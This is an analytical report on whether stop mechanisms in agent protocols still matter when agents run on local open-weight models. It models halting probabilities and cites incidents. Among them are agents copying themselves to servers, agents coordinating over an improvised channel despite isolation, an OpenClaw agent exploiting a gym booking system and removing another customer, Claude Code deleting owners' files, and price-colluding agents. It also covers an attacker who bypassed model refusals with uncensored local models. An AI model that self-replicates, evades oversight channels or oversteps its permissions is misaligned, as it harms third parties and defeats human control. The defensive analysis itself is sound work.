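*RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at AISI, tested the parts of self-replication separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tried, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each. The models struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. Today's open-weight models are far stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these results are out of date as a measure of what models can do. But people can strengthen identity checks.

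The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test against real opposition. The agents ran on closed models stronger than any that could be downloaded at the time, and Hugging Face still ended the intrusion. But the agents were trying to break in rather than to survive, so they may not have tried very hard to stay.

### Which harms open-weight models can already do

The table lists the weakest model that has succeeded at each harm in the tests described so far. Most of the researchers used hosted or lightly compressed models, so a heavily compressed copy on a home computer might do worse. An ability marked "not shown" may exist but be untested.

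| Harm | Lowest capability shown to suffice | Does an open-weight model have it? | Hardware that model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a whole unwatched network | Kimi K3, in 1 of 10 attempts | Yes, since late July 2026 | About 1,400 GB of memory at 4 bits, so a server with several data-centre GPUs |
| Finishing the same attack in most attempts | Mythos Preview, in 6 of 10 attempts | Not shown | Unknown |
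| Attacking an up-to-date Firefox | GLM-5.3, on six of six releases | Yes, since late August 2026, though Mozilla has repaired one flaw that the attacks on the latest releases needed | 377 GB at 4 bits, so a 512 GB Mac Studio |
| Attacking an outdated Chrome | GLM-5.3-Flash, in one demonstration | Yes | 160 GB at 4 bits, so a 256 GB Mac Studio |
| Helping a beginner make a biological weapon | None; models from mid-2025 gave no significant help in related laboratory work | Open models are now stronger than those models, but nobody has tested them in a comparable trial | Unknown |
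| Changing political opinions in conversation | An 8-billion-parameter model with extra training | Yes | A laptop |
| Matching an expert persuader | Not shown | Not shown | Unknown |
| Copying itself to undefended servers | Qwen3.6-27B, in 16 of 48 runs | Yes, since April 2026 | One 80 GB GPU in the test, or a gaming card with compression |
| Surviving while defenders remove copies | Not shown | Not shown | Unknown |

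## When a protocol's stop changes the outcome

People can already do some serious harm with a model on a laptop, and more with one on a large Mac. Those who argue against bothering with protocols are right that no provider can step in to stop those harms, but they also claim that a stop in an agent protocol is therefore irrelevant. To make that claim testable, we can call a protocol's stop irrelevant to an agent if removing it would not change the chance of halting that agent in time.

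### What one more halting point is worth

Suppose halting point i stops the agent in time with probability h_i, and each halting point works or fails independently of the others. The agent escapes only if all of them fail, so

chance of escape = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Haltability is 1 minus this number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same product for layers of computer security, with the same condition that the layers fail independently.

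Let E be the chance of escape without the protocol's stop, and h_p the chance that the protocol's stop works. Adding the stop lowers the chance of escape from E to E × (1 − h_p), so

gain in haltability = h_p × E.

The invented numbers below compare an agent whose model runs on a provider's servers with the same agent running a local model.

| | Provider's model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the provider stops it | 0.8 | 0 |
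| Chance that someone stops the hardware | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the target stops it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Escape without the protocol's stop (E) | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 | 1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Chance that the protocol's stop works | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain from the protocol's stop | 0.0168 | 0.084 |

The protocol's stop adds five times as much for the local agent. In both columns it halts a fifth of the agents that nothing else has halted, but in the first column the provider has already halted four out of five of the agents that would otherwise be left. Losing the provider therefore makes the protocol more valuable, contrary to the argument. Hu and Rong make a similar point without numbers when they argue for moving governance into protocols.

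Nobody has measured these probabilities for real agents, but Perez's incidents allow a very rough check. If nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them, then E was about 0.8, and an independent protocol stop that worked a fifth of the time would have added 0.16 to the chance of stopping it. That is probably too high, because a database of harms leaves out systems that somebody stopped early, and many of the incidents, such as biased risk scores, had nothing to do with agents. The test also leaves out the harm to honest users who are halted by mistake.

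### Avoiding the protocol

If b is the bypass probability, the protocol's stop works with probability h_p × (1 − b), and the gain becomes h_p × (1 − b) × E. For the local agent in the example, a bypass probability of 0.8 reduces the gain to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.0168. Without bypass, the gain was five times as large as for the agent on a provider's servers, but now the two are equal. At b = 0.95, the protocol halts about one extra local agent in 240.

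This comparison assumes that providers' customers never avoid the protocol. If half of them did, the gain for their agents would fall to 0.0084. The gain for local operators' agents would fall that low only if those operators avoided the protocol 90% of the time.

A local model raises E, which raises the value of every other stop. For a local agent, the protocol's stop adds almost nothing only if it hardly ever works, the other stops almost always work, or the operator can nearly always avoid the protocol. In practice, the last condition is the main reason to doubt protocol stops, so the claim that local models make protocol design irrelevant depends mostly on how easily operators can avoid the protocol, which isn't settled by where the model runs.

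### Whether the stops fail independently

Multiplying failure probabilities can make several weak safeguards look very strong, but the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and often they don't. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the chance that every safeguard fails at once is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that separately built programs tend to fail together simply because some cases are harder than others.

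*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a measurement of the same effect by Nogueira and colleagues, who gave 224 programming problems to twelve AI models. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

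Some agents are also harder to halt than others. An operator who hosts his own model to do harm probably hides his machine, changes accounts often and avoids any protocol that could expel him. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careless owners run half of harmful local agents and criminals run the other half.

| | Careless owners | Criminals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware stop works | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
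| Target's stop works | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Protocol's stop works, allowing for avoidance | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Escape without the protocol's stop | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Gain from the protocol's stop | 0.07 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

Each stop has the same average chance of working as it did for the local agent in the earlier example, but the average gain is 0.053 instead of 0.084. Two-thirds of that gain comes from the careless owners, whose agents were easier to stop anyway. When the same people evade every stop, the simple formula therefore overstates what a protocol adds.

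There is some evidence that criminals get around bans and revoked credentials. The security company Symantec set up a decoy model server and caught an agent that looks for other people's models to run on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, this lets the agent's operators save money, stay anonymous and avoid providers' account bans. A different criminal group spread malware inside working programs, such as PDF editors, that carried valid certificates of their publisher's identity. When an issuer revoked a certificate, the group got a new one through another shell company, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). A protocol that relied on revoking identities would face the same problem.

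The relevant bypass probability is the one among agents that somebody needs to stop, and it varies a lot with the kind of harm. The probability among all local agents could be fairly low, since most people who run models at home probably don't want to harm anyone.

### Criminals attacking strangers' machines

The argument against protocols is strongest when an operator attacks strangers' machines. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, describes one person in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The confirmed victims include universities and emergency services, and the agents took medical and personal data.

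The operator used commercial models to build the system, but these models repeatedly refused to carry out attacks. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and explained computer-crime law to the operator. The operator then switched to local models with their refusals removed, which were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes. The provider's stop therefore forced the operator to use worse models, but it didn't end the campaign.

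A protocol's stop would have had almost nothing to act on. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, the agents didn't interact with each other because the operator coordinated their work. Help Net Security reports that the operator assigned tasks through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. The agents did use MCP servers to reach their tools, but someone who runs both an agent and its MCP server controls both ends of the connection, so no other party can refuse a request.

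There were other ways to stop the campaign. Cybernews says the operator rented GPUs, so the agents may not have been strictly local, and the rental company could have cut them off. Acronis found the campaign through a badly configured server holding more than 90,000 files. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* reports that Taiwanese authorities have identified three suspects and detained two. Radar Digital is a small outlet, and its account doesn't quite fit Acronis' description of a lone operator.

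ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Attackers have to connect it to a model because it has none of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI most often found it connected to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because these showed no visible safeguards when the attacker described the work as security testing. Many of these attackers therefore still depend on a provider, although that provider does little to stop them.

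Stopping the harness didn't work either, because copies and a commercial version of ARTEX remained available after its developer took down the original code on 8 October. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that in November Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool's control panel, 1,608 of them open to the public. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some attacks moved from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A stop has to take effect within that time to change the outcome, and that includes the time someone needs to notice the attack.

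The targets' own defences may have done better. In October a group that Microsoft links to China used ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162 break-ins, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 7% of the number targeted, although the true figure may be higher. South Korean police arrested seven people who had mostly used ARTEX, but by then the seven had stolen about 8.2 million records.

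For attacks like these, the bypass probability is close to 1, because the victims' computers accept connections from anyone and don't require an attacker to use an agent protocol. The exception is a victim whose machine itself uses one. The agent that Symantec caught also searches for MCP servers that anyone can use. If those servers required a credential from every caller, the attacker couldn't get in by ignoring the rule. Protocol designers can help by making that check the default.

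### Careless owners

An agent's careless owner has no reason to avoid a protocol and usually leaves the software unmodified. He would also stop the agent himself if he knew what it was doing.

In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and booked him months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, and it removed the person in first place. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't, according to The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*. The agent ran on Claude, so Anthropic could have cut it off, but a single cancellation was enough to do the harm.

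There seems to be no well-documented case of this kind with a fully local model. A local model wouldn't have changed much in the gym case, though, because the missing stop was in the gym's software, which didn't check whether a customer was allowed to cancel someone else's booking.

A protocol could have added a second chance to stop the agent. If the gym had accepted only agents with a credential tied to a member, it could have suspended the credential after noticing the impossible booking and before the other customer was harmed. Andrew would have had little reason to evade that rule, and his agent would have needed the credential to book anything. But the gym would have had to notice the booking within minutes, and a gym that hadn't checked cancellations might not have done so.

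An owner can also fail to stop their own agent. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions an assistant that kept deleting a Meta executive's email after repeated instructions to stop. Software that cuts off the agent's access would have worked better than another instruction.

Many accidents happen too fast for anyone outside to stop. A developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A credential that expired after five minutes would still have been valid when the deletion ended. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that another developer stopped Claude too late to save his 700 GB home folder. Both agents damaged files on their owners' machines,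 where no other party could have refused them, so protocol design wouldn't have helped. Backups and limited permissions would have.

So a protocol's stop is useful against a careless owner's agent when the harm affects other people and continues long enough for one of them to react, as when the agent sends thousands of wrong orders while its owner sleeps. Even a cancel message might work, because the owner hasn't disabled the agent's response to it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a stopping text worked more than twice as often on an agent whose operator hadn't told it to ignore such signals.

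Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they can no longer reach any system. The results would give a better estimate of h_p than an invented number, at least for agents whose owners want to be able to stop them.

### Harm in dealings among agents

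Some harms arise from interactions between agents, such as fixing prices, cheating each other or passing on malicious instructions. An agent can't rig a market without taking part in it, so one that avoids the protocol often can't cause the harm. The bypass probability is therefore lower than for the invoice agent, which can email a bookkeeper instead. Whether anyone can tell which agents to stop is a harder question.

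*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language-model agents that set prices in simulated markets. Two agents instructed to value future profits raised prices 22% above the competitive level without any agreement. With three such agents the increase was 36%, but with four it was 11% and with five 3%. A 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter model raised prices 21%. Models of that size fit on a gaming graphics card, so local agents could do this with no provider to object.

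Closing the channel between such agents wouldn't necessarily help, because they can coordinate by watching each other's prices. The market's owner could expel them, but would need to know they were colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that high prices alone don't prove collusion. In a cartel, sellers must expect that if they undercut the others, the others will cut prices enough to make it unprofitable. Someone would have to test how the agents react to undercutting, so the chance of stopping them in time may be low even if they can't leave.

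The market's owner could do more by choosing which agents to admit. In the same experiments, pairing a patient agent with one that sought only immediate profit cut the price increase to 10%, and agents using an older learning method couldn't sustain collusion with language models. Admitting more sellers, and more varied ones, might protect buyers without halting any agent, though these results come from simulated markets and may not carry over to real ones.

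The owner may also not want to intervene. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing collusion through public rules, describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents. A stop gives very little protection if the platform that controls it profits from the harm, even if the stop works technically.

Fraud has already happened in at least one agent market, the market for add-ons. Help Net Security reports that researchers found more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills. Skills are packages of instructions and code that users install to give their agents new abilities. The malicious ones posed as useful tools and installed programs that stole data or mined cryptocurrency. Their makers needed OpenClaw users to find them, so removing the packages from directories would cut off new victims. But the makers could upload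 the same code under another name unless the directory made new identities hard or expensive to get.

A protocol can also let one firm's stop protect others, which the formula misses because it treats stops as separate. Suppose a fraudulent agent bills 300 firms' purchasing agents, and each firm has an independent 1% chance of noticing on the first day. The chance that at least one of them notices that day is about 95%. If the protocol carries a shared revocation list, that firm's complaint protects every firm that checks the list, instead of only the firm that complained.

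Local models make a protocol's stop most valuable when malicious instructions pass from agent to agent, because the agents share a communication channel but have no common model provider. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a firm can't see or control the path by which another organisation's compromised agent infects its own.

Such instructions are common on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts there, about 41,800, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Some were attempts to collect passwords or get agents to run commands on their owners' computers. The study didn't establish how often agents obeyed. In one live test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, even when the tester encoded them or hid them in an image. That is only one agent, but it suggests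 that agents exposed to such instructions don't always follow them. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested self-spreading ideas in a small simulated network, where the researchers think spreading was easier than it would be on Moltbook.

When an instruction spreads between agents, the chance of halting one agent matters less than how many others each infected agent infects. Suppose each infects 1.5 others on average. If the protocol blocks 20% of transmissions, the average falls to 1.2 and the instruction keeps spreading. If it blocks 40%, the average falls to 0.9, and an outbreak that starts with one agent ends after reaching about ten agents on average. A stop that usually fails against an individual agent can therefore still end an outbreak if it brings the average below 1.

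A protocol can block only the transmissions that pass through it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that move between people's separate assistants only through files they share. If each infected agent caused an average of 1.5 new infections, 0.5 of them through files, blocking 40% of the rest would lower the average to 1.1, and the malicious instruction would continue to spread.

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents coordinated over a channel nobody had provided, although the company meant to keep them isolated. This is the strongest evidence that protocol design doesn't matter even for harms among agents, because agents that can make their own channel can avoid any stop in the official one.

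People can also detect and close improvised channels. Such a channel has to run over something like a shared folder, a website or a company's network, and the owner can shut it. If h_c is the probability that the owner does so in time, the chance of stopping the agents' coordination is h_p × (1 − b) + h_c × b. With h_p at 0.2, b at 0.8 and h_c at 0.1, that is 0.12, and two-thirds of it comes from closing the improvised channel. Protocol design can raise h_c somewhat, since improvised traffic is easier to spot on a network where every honest agent uses the same protocol.

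The July incident only partly supports this reply. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. In that case, though, the target stopped the attack, which doesn't show that anyone could have closed the agents' channel in time. Testing agents in groups might expose such channels earlier, which is why Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations run their drills with agents working together.

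### Local agents that call a closed model

Many agents won't be purely local. An operator can run a small model at home for routine steps and send the hard ones to a closed model, which restores part of the provider's stop. If the agent needs k hard steps and the provider refuses each with probability r, the chance that the provider refuses at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^k.

With 20 hard steps and a 5% chance of refusal at each, the chance of at least one refusal is 64%. If any refusal ended the job, the protocol's gain in the first example would be 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.42, or about 0.03, which is between the gains for a provider's model and a fully local one.

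A refusal often doesn't end the job. The operator in Taiwan used commercial models to build infrastructure and weaker local models for attacks, rather than sending the hard steps to the better models. This is the clearest documented case of a mixed system, if models on rented GPUs count as local. Each provider saw only its own part of the work, and requests to build infrastructure look much less suspicious than requests to break into a hospital. iAfrica reports that an attacker on South Korean banks also combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents, but doesn't say which model ARTEX used.

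Providers can also restrict the harness. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude subscribers could no longer use their subscriptions directly with outside harnesses such as OpenClaw. This left other routes open. The agent that hacked the gym in August still ran on Claude, probably through a key or Anthropic's own command-line program, according to The Indian Express. If an attacker uses a stolen key, a provider that bans the account punishes the key's owner instead of the attacker.

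The provider's stop matters most when the task has steps too hard for any model the operator can run, because a refusal may then end the attempt.

Operators' dependence on closed models for hard steps could also make a protocol harder to avoid. If closed models answered only agents that presented a credential from a recognised issuer, an operator who left the protocol would lose access to those models too. Revoking the credential would then stop the hard steps at every participating provider at once, so the operator could not continue by opening an account with another. Providers would have to agree on issuers and would lose customers who prefer to stay anonymous. Revocation would not stop the steps that a local model can handle.
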